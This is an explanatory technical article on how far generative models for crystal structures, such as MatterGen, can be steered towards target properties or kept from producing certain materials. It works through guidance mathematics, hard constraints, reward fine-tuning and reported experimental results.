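# Controllability of generative models for materials discovery

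## Crystals, generators and what it means to control them

Generative models for materials discovery are machine-learning models that learn from databases of known crystals and output new crystal structures. Many also accept a request for certain chemical elements, a symmetry, or a value of a property such as the band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current). Materials scientists call this inverse design because it goes from a wanted property to a structure, the reverse of ordinary calculation. A prominent example is Microsoft Research's MatterGen. The preprint *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) described the model, and *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) added a laboratory test. Controllability concerns how far a request determines the output and whether anyone can ensure that the model never produces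 certain structures.

### How a crystal is written down

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, so describing the repeating block, called the unit cell, describes the whole crystal. The description has three parts: the element of each atom, the position of each atom, and the lattice, which is the shape and size of the cell. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (De Breuck, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's shorthand for these as (A, X, L). Three edge lengths and three angles define the lattice. Positions are usually given as fractions of the edge lengths.

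Rock salt, NaCl, takes very little information to describe. Its smallest repeating block holds two atoms, with sodium at (0, 0, 0) and chlorine at (½, ½, ½). The block's three edges each measure about 3.99 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and meet at 60°. Textbooks usually draw a larger cube, 5.64 Å along the edge with four atoms of each element, because it makes the symmetry visible, with each atom surrounded by six of the other element at 2.82 Å. Both descriptions give the same crystal. This ambiguity complicates learning, so Zeni and colleagues convert every training structure to one standard cell.

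The space group of a crystal is the full set of rotations, reflections, inversions and shifts that leave it unchanged. There are 230 space groups, and rock salt belongs to a highly symmetric one, Fm-3m. Each space group has its own list of permitted sites, called Wyckoff positions, and in rock salt both elements occupy sites whose coordinates are fixed by symmetry. Specifying the group and the two sites therefore leaves only the edge length to choose. A model that treats positions and lattice as free numbers has to get twelve numbers right. If it places the chlorine a hundredth of an ångström off in an arbitrary direction, then strictly speaking the crystal loses every symmetry except repetition, a case crystallographers label P1.

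Zeni and colleagues found that MatterGen generates P1 structures disproportionately often compared with its training data, especially for larger crystals. However, a P1 label alone is weak evidence of a bad structure. Generators usually export a Crystallographic Information File (CIF), a standard text format that lists the cell, a symmetry label and the atoms. CamML's public teaching notebook *MatterGen in Practice* shows a MatterGen file marked P1 and explains that the model does not enforce higher symmetry, so later processing must find any symmetry that is present.

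### Energy, stability and the SUN rate

Whether a recorded structure could exist depends first on its energy. Researchers usually compute this energy with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that takes a set of atoms and their positions and returns the energy, the forces on the atoms, and properties such as the band gap. They let the atoms follow the forces until they settle, a step called relaxation, and then record the energy. The computation required rises steeply with the number of atoms.

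Machine-learned interatomic potentials (MLIPs) learn from large sets of DFT results and predict energies and forces with orders of magnitude less computation than DFT. In *Generative design of inorganic materials*, Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that a potential can only be as accurate as the DFT results it learned from. They add that potentials may perform poorly on metastable phases (structures that persist although a lower-energy alternative exists) and on disordered ones, because the training data mostly show atoms near equilibrium. A generator is quite likely to output such structures.

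A compound is stable only if it has a lower energy than every mixture of other substances with the same overall composition. Forming rock salt (NaCl) from sodium and chlorine releases about 2.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom, so on a plot of energy against composition the pure elements lie at zero and NaCl at −2.1. Suppose a generator outputs a compound Na₃Cl, and DFT gives it an energy of −1.00 eV per atom. That is lower than the energy of the pure elements, but higher than the −1.05 average of a mixture in which half the atoms form rock salt and the other half sodium metal. Na₃Cl therefore lies 0.05 eV per atom above the line that joins its stable neighbours, and this height is its energy above hull. The hull is the chain of such lines through the most stable phases, or a surface when there are more than two elements.

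The standard score for generators, the SUN rate, builds on this number. It is the share of outputs that are stable, unique and novel, and each criterion depends on a threshold. Zeni and colleagues count a structure as stable if it lies within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull after relaxation, as unique if it matches no other output of the same method, and as novel if it matches nothing in a reference collection of about 970,000 structures. Where only structures on the hull count as stable, the looser rate is called MSUN, with M for metastable. *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) defines novelty against the training set alone, which is easier to satisfy than a check against a larger database.

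The choice of reference database can greatly affect how stable generated structures appear. Of 1,024 MatterGen structures, 78% fell within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results, and 13% lay below that hull, which would make them more stable than anything the database contained at their compositions. For the same structures, a larger combined database gave shares of 75% and 3%. It contained more competing materials, so most of the 13% were no longer below the hull, but the share within 0.1 eV per atom barely changed. The sample is also fairly small, as Metni and colleagues warn that comparisons of stability rates are noisy below roughly 10,000 structures.

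Even an exact hull energy would not show whether a chemist can make the material. The calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero and zero pressure, but synthesis happens in a furnace or a solution, where heat shifts the balance between phases and an unwanted one may form first. In an appendix to the preprint, Zeni and colleagues note that laboratories routinely make materials that lie above the hull and have failed to make many that lie on it. Diamond, for example, lies above the hull because graphite has the lower energy at ordinary pressure. Metni and colleagues call a low energy above hull necessary but not sufficient for synthesis, but what counts as low depends on the class of compound. According to Zeni and colleagues' appendix, some carbides and nitrides can be made at 0.1 to 1 eV per atom above the hull, but intermetallic compounds only at a few thousandths of an eV per atom.

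Sometimes the desired structure lies above the hull. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) deals with oxides of hafnium and zirconium, whose useful ferroelectric form (one with an electric polarisation that a voltage can flip) typically lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the ground state. The researchers therefore requested structures near 0.1 eV per atom from MatterGen, because a request for zero would have targeted the wrong phase.

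### Two families of generator, and the older alternative

A crystal generator learns a probability distribution over structures. De Breuck and colleagues explain why this can work with an idealised picture from physics, in which an arrangement with energy $E$ occurs with probability proportional to $\exp(-E/k_BT)$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Low-energy arrangements are therefore the most common, and a model that reproduces the distribution of known crystals should mostly output plausible ones without computing any energies. Real databases depart from this picture because they record what people chose to make or calculate, and some elements and structure types appear far too often.

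To train a diffusion model, an algorithm adds noise to known crystals in many small steps, and the network learns to reverse each step. To generate a crystal, the model starts from pure noise and applies the learned reversal repeatedly. In MatterGen, the noise acts separately on each part of the crystal's description: positions drift towards an even spread through the cell, the lattice towards a roughly cubic box of average density, and each element towards a blank "masked" label. Generating rock salt would begin with two unlabelled atoms at random places in a random box, and the labels, positions and box would settle together over 1,000 steps. Flow models are closely related, but they learn a field of velocities that carries noise to structures along a smoother path. According to Metni and colleagues, they take a few hundred steps, compared with hundreds to thousands for diffusion.

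Language models write the structure as text, one token (a short piece of text, such as an element symbol or a digit) at a time. The probability of the whole file is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

CrystaLLM learned this way from 2.3 million CIF files. Crystal-text-LLM adapted Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, to the same kind of file. CrystalFormer and WyFormer use a more compact text based on space groups and Wyckoff positions, which describes rock salt by its group, two occupied sites and a cell size. Control works differently than in diffusion because everything a language model has already written constrains what follows, and the model cannot go back to repair an early mistake. A diffusion model adjusts all positions and the lattice at every step. Some systems combine the two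 approaches, such as FlowLLM, in which a language model drafts the structure and a flow model refines it.

Other designs include variational autoencoders and adversarial networks, but Metni and colleagues judge that newer architectures have overtaken them. The review *Machine Learning for Designing Perovskites and Perovskite‐Inspired Solar Materials* likewise treats language models and diffusion models as the two main branches.

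Before generators, computational discovery mostly meant screening or searching. Screening predicts a property for each candidate on a list and keeps the best. A search program such as USPEX or AIRSS takes a fixed composition, tries many arrangements of its atoms, and relaxes each one with DFT. The number of possible materials limits both methods. The largest explorations have covered between one million and ten million materials, while Zeni and colleagues cite an estimate of ten billion possible four-element compounds, counting only the ratios of elements. On five-element systems, MatterGen found more structures on the hull with 10,240 samples than random search did with 600,000 or element substitution in known crystals did with about 70,000. On three- and four-element systems, substitution matched MatterGen or was more efficient, so MatterGen's advantage over substitution depends on the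 number of elements.

A list does have one property that a generator lacks. Anyone can read it through beforehand, and nothing outside it can come out.

### Three meanings of control

People who speak of controlling a generator may have any of three things in mind.

- Targeting: the output has what the request specified, for instance a band gap near 3 eV.
- Validity: every output is physically possible, with sensible distances between atoms and an energy not far above the hull.
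- Exclusion: the model reliably does not produce members of some class, such as compounds of a toxic element, whatever anyone requests.

Write $x$ for a structure and $c$ for a request. Targeting means that $P(x \in T_c \mid c)$ is high, where $T_c$ is the set of structures that satisfy the request. Validity means that $P(x \in V \mid c)$ stays close to 1 for every $c$, where $V$ is the set of possible structures. Exclusion means that $P(x \in B \mid c)$ stays close to 0 for every $c$, including requests from someone trying to obtain $B$, where $B$ is the unwanted class. A targeting rate of 60% can be excellent, since the user discards the rest, but a model that avoids the unwanted class 99% of the time still has a 63% chance of producing at least one member of it in 100 independent attempts.

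Control engineering has stricter definitions, and Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, carry them over to generative models. An output is reachable from a given starting state if some sequence of inputs leads to it. The system is controllable on a set of outputs if every starting state can reach the whole set. It is calibrated if the output follows the control setting directly. Their method treats the model as a closed box and estimates what is reachable from samples. Sort the possible measurements into $N$ bins, ignore any bin with probability below $p$, and accept a chance $\delta$ of missing something. The number of samples $m$ must then satisfy

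$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

With 20 bins, $p$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, about 600 samples are enough. Lowering $p$ to 0.1% raises this to about 6,000. The guarantee suits targeting well but is poorly suited to exclusion, because it does not cover anything rarer than $p$ and the samples come from an assumed distribution of requests that a determined misuser has no reason to follow. Cheng and colleagues found control fragile and heavily dependent on the setting, but they tested language and text-to-image models, so their contribution for crystals is the definitions and the method.

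MatterGen shows how a model can succeed in one sense and fail in another. For the preprint, Zeni and colleagues trained a version on space-group labels, picked 14 groups at random from those with at least 1,000 training examples, and generated 256 structures for each. Of the resulting SUN structures, 20% on average had the requested symmetry. The other four in five were stable, unique, novel and wrong. (The researchers consider 20% a good result, since most earlier models struggled to produce highly symmetric crystals at all.)

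A model can meet property targets and still fail to exclude an element completely. In a different test, Zeni and colleagues requested magnets with a high magnetic density and a low score for supply-chain risk, and the SUN structures clustered narrowly around both values. Cobalt and gadolinium, which are common in magnets with supply problems, were "almost completely eliminated". The request hadn't mentioned cobalt, so its near-absence was a side effect of the risk score. That result would satisfy a magnet designer, but not someone who needed a guarantee of no cobalt.

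### Where control can act

Between the database and the finished sample there are six places where somebody can intervene.

1. Training data. Zeni and colleagues trained MatterGen on 607,683 structures, all with at most 20 atoms per cell and close to the hull, and the model is most dependable in that region. Leaving material out does not stop a model from producing it, however. The team withheld the known structures of several well-explored chemical systems, and MatterGen still found structures on the hull there. It also regenerated more than 2,000 experimentally verified crystals that it had never seen. They meant this as a test of generalisation, and it is good news for discovery. For anyone hoping to achieve exclusion by deleting data it is a warning.
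2. Training objective. The basic objective rewards a model for reproducing its data. Developers can then fine-tune it on structures with property labels, or use reinforcement learning, in which a reward pushes the model towards wanted properties.
3. Sampling. This is where the request enters, along with the guidance strength that sets its weight. Some requests can be hard constraints: a list of elements or a space group is part of how a crystal is written down, so a suitable model can simply hold it fixed. A band gap depends on the entire structure at once, and there the model can only learn to lean in the right direction.
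4. Filtering. Researchers discard outputs after generation with an interatomic potential, with DFT, or with chemical rules. Filtering works on any generator, and it is as good as the filter.
5. Release of the model. MatterGen's code and trained weights are public. The CamML notebook downloads them and gives students sliders for the band-gap target and the guidance strength. After a release of this kind, sampling and filtering are in the user's hands, and with the fine-tuning code so is part of the training.
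6. The laboratory. Somebody has to decide what to make. In MatterGen's experimental test, automatic filters cut the candidates to 75 and experts chose four of those. Recatala-Gomez and colleagues want measurements to flow back and correct the generator, and they expect that AI agents could soon run such loops partly or fully, which would thin out the human decisions at this stage.

None of these requires anyone to know how the network arrives at a structure. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes in its inner layers while it processes an input. MatterGen has 512 of them for each atom at each of four layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal features and computations produce a network's outputs. One way to do this is to train a small predictor, called a probe, to read a property from the activations. MatterGen's ordinary conditioning already changes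 the activations. Before each layer, an added module turns the request into a vector and adds it to the activations of every atom. The model learns these vectors during training, and nobody needs to understand them for the conditioning to work.

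## How a request changes what the model samples

A request slightly shifts each of MatterGen's 1,000 denoising steps. Because of the mathematical form of that shift, a stronger request makes the generated materials less varied, and no guidance strength can guarantee that an element is excluded.

### Denoising three things at once

Noise acts on the elements, positions and lattice separately, but a single network learns to remove it from all three, and its estimate for each depends on the current state of the other two. For example, if one atom in a half-formed rock salt cell is already labelled sodium, that label affects which element the network predicts for the other atom and where it places that atom.

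The network estimates a score for the positions and lattice. The score is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of crystals at noise level $t$, and it points in the direction in which probability rises fastest. For a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score at $x$ is $-x$, so it pushes a value of 3 towards zero much more strongly than it pushes a value of 0.1. Each denoising step moves the crystal along the score and adds fresh noise. MatterGen then corrects the positions and lattice once more before moving to the next noise level.

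Elements need different treatment because there is nothing halfway between sodium and chlorine. At every noising step, Zeni and colleagues either keep an atom's element label or replace it with the mask. In the reverse direction, an atom therefore receives its element once and keeps it. In a version trained on a smaller dataset, the SUN rate fell from 22.6% to 4.3% when the team instead added ordinary Gaussian noise to a numerical code for the elements.

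### Teaching the model a property

The base model learns from structures without property labels, so it cannot respond to a request for a band gap. Fine-tuning adds this ability through the modules that feed the request into the activations, which are called adapters. With $g$ for the vector that encodes the requested value and $H_j$ for the activations of atom $j$, each of the four layers receives

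$$H'_j = H_j + f_{\text{mix}}\big(f_{\text{adapter}}(g)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{a property is requested}].$$

The last factor is 1 when there is a request and 0 when the request is blank. The function $f_{\text{mix}}$ starts at zero, so when fine-tuning begins, the model behaves exactly like the base model, which already produces mostly stable crystals. Training then adjusts all the weights, including those of the original network, which produces a new model for that property. Zeni and colleagues note as a limitation that every combination of properties needs its own fine-tuning run.

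Zeni and colleagues used the adapters because labels are scarce. They had 605,000 structures with a magnetic density from DFT, 42,000 with a band gap, and only 5,000 with a bulk modulus (a material's resistance to uniform compression).

### Classifier-free guidance

A fine-tuned network can give two scores for the same noisy crystal, one with the request $c$ and one with the request left blank. Classifier-free guidance combines them, using the guidance strength $\gamma$:

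$$\tilde{s}(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c).$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the request has no effect on the sampler, and at $\gamma = 1$ the sampler uses the conditional score alone. Above 1, it goes past the conditional score, away from the unconditional one.

Bayes' rule shows what this combination aims at. Since $p(x \mid c) = p(c \mid x)\,p(x)/p(c)$, and $p(c)$ does not depend on $x$, the conditional score equals $\nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$. Substituting this gives

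$$\tilde{s}(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla_x \log\big[p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}\big].$$

The guided score is therefore the score of a tilted distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$. The first factor is larger for plausible crystals, and the second is larger for crystals that fit the request. Earlier methods trained a separate classifier to estimate $p(c \mid x)$. Here the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores replaces that classifier, which is why the method is called classifier-free guidance. For elements, MatterGen combines log-probabilities instead of scores, using the same weights.

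Zeni and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ in all their conditional experiments. This setting treats the request as if two independent measurements had both returned the value $c$.

### A worked example

Take a property $y$, rescaled so that its values among plausible crystals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The request is $c = 2$, and labels are imprecise, so $p(c \mid y)$ is a normal density centred on $y$ with standard deviation 1. The tilted distribution is then proportional to

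$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}y^2\right)\exp\left(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(2-y)^2\right),$$

which is a normal distribution with mean $2\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ and variance $1/(1+\gamma)$. If the user accepts anything between 1.5 and 2.5, the targeting rate is the share of the distribution in that window.

| Guidance strength γ | Mean | Standard deviation | Share between 1.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6% |
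| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.58 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 48% |

At $\gamma = 1$, the sampler reproduces the conditional distribution faithfully, and the mean is only 1 because of errors in the labels. Crystals near 1 are much more common than crystals near 2, so a label of 2 often belongs to a crystal with a lower true value and an error that raised its label. Stronger guidance compensates for this, and at $\gamma = 10$ the share in the window reaches 84%.

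Strong guidance also reduces diversity. The user asked for a narrow spread in $y$, but the exponent $\gamma$ also acts on every other difference between crystals that affects how well they fit the request. Suppose two families of crystals are equally common, and $p(c \mid x)$ is 0.6 for one and 0.3 for the other. The better-fitting family outnumbers the other 2 to 1 in the samples at $\gamma = 1$, 4 to 1 at $\gamma = 2$ and 8 to 1 at $\gamma = 3$. A chemist might prefer the second family because it is easier to make, but strong guidance leaves fewer examples of it to choose from.

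### Why a real sampler misses the tilted distribution

The derivation above holds at each noise level separately, but sampling passes through all of them. The guided score corresponds to adding noise to a distribution and then tilting it, which gives a different result from tilting first and then adding noise. The sampler therefore follows a sequence of scores that doesn't lead to the intended distribution.

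In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) solved a Gaussian case exactly. Their case is the example above on a different scale, with the request at the average value, so their result gives the correct widths for the table. At $\gamma = 3$, the tilted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, but a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives 0.44 and a deterministic one gives 0.35, so both lose more diversity than the formula predicts.

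The mean can also shift. For the request $c = 2$ at $\gamma = 2$, solving the deterministic equations gives a mean of 1.62, while the tilted distribution has a mean of 1.33. At $\gamma = 5$ the sampler's mean is 2.33, above the requested value, although the mean of the tilted distribution never exceeds 2. A user who raises the guidance strength to get closer to a target can therefore overshoot it.

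Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived a general expression for the deterministic sampler. It multiplies the tilted distribution by the correction

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma(\gamma-1)\int g^2(s)\,\big\lVert \nabla \log p_s(x_s \mid c) - \nabla \log p_s(x_s)\big\rVert^2\,ds\right),$$

where $g(s)$ sets the rate of noising and the integral runs along the path $x_s$ that leads to the sample. The correction disappears at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. At higher settings it suppresses samples whose paths cross regions where the two scores disagree strongly. MatterGen adds fresh noise at each step, makes extra corrections and handles elements as discrete labels, so this expression doesn't describe its output exactly either.

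All of these results assume perfect scores, but a trained network makes errors, and guidance multiplies the error in the conditional score by $\gamma$. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that, for mixtures of simple distributions, sufficiently strong guidance produces samples outside the range of the data if the scores have any error at all. For a crystal generator, such samples could have atoms almost on top of one another. The theorem does not give the strength at which this begins for a particular model, so users have to find it by experiment.

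### Adding a constraint during sampling

Some requests do not need fine-tuning. If a program can calculate how badly a structure violates a constraint, and the result changes smoothly as the atoms move, the gradient of that violation can steer the sampler directly. *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (De Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to MatterGen for constraints on volume per atom, the number of neighbours around an atom, and combinations of local motifs.

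Their method has to deal with the fact that a half-noised crystal has no meaningful volume or neighbour count. At each step, the algorithm uses the score to estimate the finished crystal $\hat{x}_0$ and evaluates the property $f(\hat{x}_0)$ on that estimate. A loss $\ell$ measures the distance from the request, and the algorithm subtracts the gradient of the loss from the score:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x) - \nabla_x\, \ell\big(c, f(\hat{x}_0)\big).$$

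Suppose the request is 12 cubic ångströms per atom and the estimated crystal has 15. The gradient then pushes the sample towards a smaller cell, while the original score keeps the atoms in a plausible arrangement. The algorithm can add noise back and repeat the step several times, which gives the gradient and the score more chances to balance but takes more computation. Users can switch the guidance off in the earliest steps, when the estimate is poor.

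The formula again describes a tilt, this time towards $p(x)\,e^{-\ell}$, so these constraints are soft too. The function $f$ can be a neural network, including a probe that predicts a property from the generator's own activations. The advantage of these constraints is that users can try requests with hardly any labelled examples, such as unusually dense phases. But De Lambilly and colleagues report cases in which more of the raw outputs had the requested feature and the yield of useful candidates after energy checks did not improve.

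### Constraints that hold by construction

A hard constraint removes options from the sampler instead of making them less likely. Chang, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Space Group Equivariant Crystal Diffusion*, built a generator called SGEquiDiff that chooses the parts of a crystal in a fixed order:

$$p(G)\; p(L \mid G)\; p(W, A \mid L, G)\; p(X \mid W, A, L, G).$$

Here $G$ is the space group, $L$ the lattice, $W$ the Wyckoff positions, $A$ the elements and $X$ the coordinates. A user who wants a particular space group fixes $G$, and everything sampled after it must be consistent with that group. Rock salt's space group, for example, requires a lattice with three equal edges and right angles, so the edge length is the only lattice parameter left to sample.

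The coordinates also fit the space group, because the network moves atoms only in ways that preserve the group's symmetries. In rock salt, several mirror planes and rotation axes pass through each sodium atom. Any displacement of that atom must be unchanged by all of those reflections and rotations, and only a displacement of zero is, so the atom stays on its site throughout denoising. If a site allows some freedom, such as movement along a line, the atom can move only within that freedom. MatterGen, by contrast, receives the space group as a label and often generates structures that don't have it.

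Because the model builds a crystal in order, a user can also fix one part and have the model fill in the rest. Chang and colleagues suggest that this could produce crystals whose lattice matches that of another material, so that one can grow on top of the other.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCrys*, describe a different generator, in which the space group can change during sampling but every intermediate prediction must obey a set of rules. In simplified notation, its sampler draws from

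$$\tilde{p}(x) \propto p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{legal}}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a legal structure and 0 for any other. The rules require, for instance, that every site exists in the chosen space group and that no two atoms share a fixed point. The sampler rejects proposals that break them, and the researchers prove that the accepted ones follow the restricted distribution exactly. Legal here means only that the structure passes these rules, and a legal crystal can still be unstable.

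The same method works for elements. At each step, MatterGen's network gives every atom a probability for each element. A program that sets the probability of cobalt to zero at every step and rescales the rest will never output cobalt. This mask guarantees only that the crystals contain no cobalt. They may still be poor if the training data included few good cobalt-free crystals of the requested kind.

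### Changing the model with a reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of intervening while it samples. The model generates structures, a program gives each one a reward $r(x)$, and training makes high-reward structures more likely. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (2025) applies this to CrystalFormer, with rewards from an interatomic potential or a model that predicts properties. Its objective is to maximise

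$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the base model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of the new model, $p_\theta$, has moved from that of the old one, and $\tau$ sets how much this counts. The best possible solution is

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\tau},$$

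which is once more a tilted distribution. In the worked example, a reward of $-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$ with $\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives exactly the row for $\gamma = 2$. Weakening the penalty has the same effect as raising the guidance strength: the outputs fit the request better and vary less.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can be any number that a program can compute, even if it has no gradient, and training doesn't require a labelled dataset. However, the model must be trained again for each new objective. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) presents MatInvent, which treats the denoising steps as a sequence of decisions. In each round, it trains on the better-scoring half of the new structures and 10 from a store of earlier ones. According to the paper, without the penalty the model may overfit to the reward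 and lose what it learned about valid crystals.

Rewards and hard constraints can be combined. *Symmetry- and Property-Aware Crystal Generation with Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Materials Design* (2026) applies a reward to a generator that works only on the symmetrically distinct part of a crystal. A fixed procedure then rebuilds the whole crystal from the space group, and only the rebuilt crystal is scored.

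### Limits that follow from the mathematics

A tilted distribution can only reweight what the model has learned, so requests for rare property values are less reliable. Suppose the fine-tuning set contains 5,000 crystals with the property distribution of the worked example. About 300 of them lie between 1.5 and 2.5, so the network has some examples to learn from in that range. A request for $c = 5$ at $\gamma = 2$ gives a target distribution with a mean of 3.33, and only about two of the 5,000 crystals lie above that. The conditional score there is mostly extrapolation, and guidance amplifies its errors.

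In one task, MatterGen's target was a bulk modulus of 400 GPa, but only two materials in the labelled set had values that high. MatterGen still produced new candidates above the target, so extrapolation can succeed, but the method does not guarantee it. In MatterGen's model card, the documentation published with the model, Daniel Zügner recommends at least several thousand labelled structures with good coverage of the requested range, and warns that performance may degrade at extreme values.

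Conflicting requests fail less visibly. Suppose two properties trade off perfectly, so that a crystal with a value of $y$ for one has $-y$ for the other, and a user requests 2 for both. The two likelihoods shift the distribution equally in opposite directions, so the tilted distribution has a mean of 0. Its standard deviation is 0.45 at $\gamma = 2$, and stronger guidance concentrates the samples further around this compromise, which satisfies neither request. The outputs may still look stable. Real trade-offs are rarely perfect, and a user may not know beforehand how severe one is.

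Errors in the surrogate, the fast predictor that stands in for DFT or an experiment, create a different problem because optimisation favours crystals whose values are overestimated. Let the true value $y$ again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the surrogate's prediction be $y$ plus a random error. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar crystals and 2 for unfamiliar ones. Crystals with a predicted value of 4 then have an average true value of 3.2 if they are familiar, but only 0.8 if they are unfamiliar.

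High predictions are also much more common among unfamiliar crystals, because the surrogate's errors on them are larger. Even if only 1% of candidates are unfamiliar, they make up about two-thirds of those with a predicted value above 4. A user who keeps only the top scorers therefore gets mostly crystals that the surrogate has overestimated. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, since each round trains the model to produce more of whatever scored well. Constraint gradients can also steer the model toward these crystals if a neural network predicts the property.

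The KL penalty reduces this exploitation by keeping the model near crystals that resemble its training data, where a surrogate is usually more accurate. It doesn't correct the surrogate, and a strong penalty also blocks unusual crystals that a user may want. Checking the top-scoring crystals with an independent, more accurate method is a better safeguard. Zeni and colleagues used their interatomic potential only for intermediate filtering and computed the final stability figures with DFT. For the extreme bulk modulus search, however, they fine-tuned MatterGen on labels from a machine-learned predictor, and a model trained on such labels also learns the predictor's errors.

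### Making an output rare and making it impossible

Soft guidance is poorly suited to excluding materials, because the product $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$ is zero only where one of its factors is zero, and a trained network almost never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose an atom can become either cobalt or iron, and the network gives cobalt a probability of 10% with no request and 2% under a request for low supply-chain risk. Guidance at $\gamma = 2$ weights cobalt by $0.02^2/0.10$ and iron by $0.98^2/0.90$, so cobalt's probability drops to 0.37%. At $\gamma = 3$ it is 0.07%. If a crystal has ten such atoms and the choices are independent, about 3.7% of crystals still contain cobalt at $\gamma = 2$. In MatterGen's magnet test, the joint request likewise almost eliminated cobalt without ruling it out.

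Removing an element from the training data comes closer to excluding it from the output. According to the model card, MatterGen's training set contained no noble gases, no technetium or promethium, and nothing with an atomic number above 84. Training on such data lowers the probabilities of those elements, but only a mask, or a filter that discards finished structures containing them, excludes them completely.

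Masks work for elements because a program can read the element of each atom directly. The same is true of the space group, the occupied sites and the number of atoms. Toxicity can't be read this way because it depends on the whole compound and on how the body absorbs it. Patients swallow barium sulphate before some X-ray examinations, but barium carbonate is a rat poison. A mask on barium would forbid both, and would still allow toxic compounds made from permitted elements. A developer could train a toxicity predictor to guide the sampler or filter its outputs, but the exclusion would be only as reliable as the predictor.

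## Computer experiments on property and structure targets

A program can check exactly whether an output has the requested elements, space group, density or bond counts. Band gaps and magnetisation must be estimated with DFT or a surrogate model, and errors in those estimates affect the reported hit rate. Results on composition and geometry are therefore easier to trust than results on electronic or magnetic properties, even when the hit rates are similar.

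### Elements, space groups and valence

Zeni and colleagues tested MatterGen on requests for specific sets of elements, using 27 chemical systems, nine each with three, four and five elements. Each group of nine contained three well-explored, three partly explored and three unexplored systems. They fine-tuned MatterGen to accept a chemical system and an energy above hull, requested 0 eV per atom, and compared the results with element substitution and random structure search. All three methods used the same interatomic potential, MatterSim, to relax and filter candidates before DFT. MatterGen had the highest rate of stable, unique and new (SUN) structures in every category, based on 100 structures per system.

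The methods are closer in the number of structures they found on the hull. For vanadium, strontium and oxygen, MatterGen found three new structures and one known, substitution found three new and two known, and random search found one new and one known. The paper claims that MatterGen found the most hull structures in well-explored and partly explored systems, but does not claim this for unexplored systems, where a discovery method would be most useful.

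In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published for the paper, one referee asked whether a dip in performance at four elements was noise, since nine systems per group is a small sample. Another objected to the stability threshold of 0.1 eV per atom, because counting only structures below the combined hull cuts the stable share by a factor of 25. The threshold affects every conditional result that uses SUN structures, since most of the successes lie slightly above the hull. Both referees accepted the revised paper, which kept the threshold but explained it at more length.

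MatterGen did worse on space groups, where only about a fifth of SUN structures had the requested symmetry. A referee asked why the rate stayed below 40%, when developers of image generators can usually fine-tune a diffusion model to a given target. A colleague questioned the random choice of 14 space groups. Most known compounds belong to a small number of groups, so comparing common and rare groups would have been more informative.

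Chemists also check a formula by its valences, the charges that atoms usually carry in compounds. Sodium usually has a charge of +1 and chlorine −1, so NaCl balances and the hypothetical Na₃Cl does not. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling*, built valence into a two-stage generator called CrysVCD. A language model for chemical formulas proposes the composition, and a diffusion model then predicts a crystal structure. The researchers estimated energy above hull and thermal conductivity with interatomic potentials, and dielectric constants with a surrogate model. The charge balance of a CrysVCD formula is easy to verify, but its properties are still estimates. Valence doesn't help with alloys, because their atoms have no such charges to balance, so a neutrality rule either forbids them or has no effect on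 them.

### Local geometry without retraining

De Lambilly and colleagues tested their constraint guidance in five chemical systems, with several hundred to several thousand structures per batch. They generated guided and unguided batches from the same MatterGen weights. In one test, the target was boron with a volume of 7.0 cubic ångströms per atom, close to that of γ-boron, the densest known form. γ-boron has 28 atoms in its cell, more than the 20 MatterGen can handle, so the model could not reproduce it. About 60% of guided samples came within 0.25 cubic ångströms of the target, compared with about 20% of unguided ones. The best candidates resembled γ-boron without matching it.

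The other requests concerned coordination numbers, the number of neighbours of one element around an atom of another. After generation, the researchers removed duplicates, structures already in reference databases, and structures more than 0.2 eV per atom above the hull. They calculated the energies with an interatomic potential called GRACE, without relaxing the structures.

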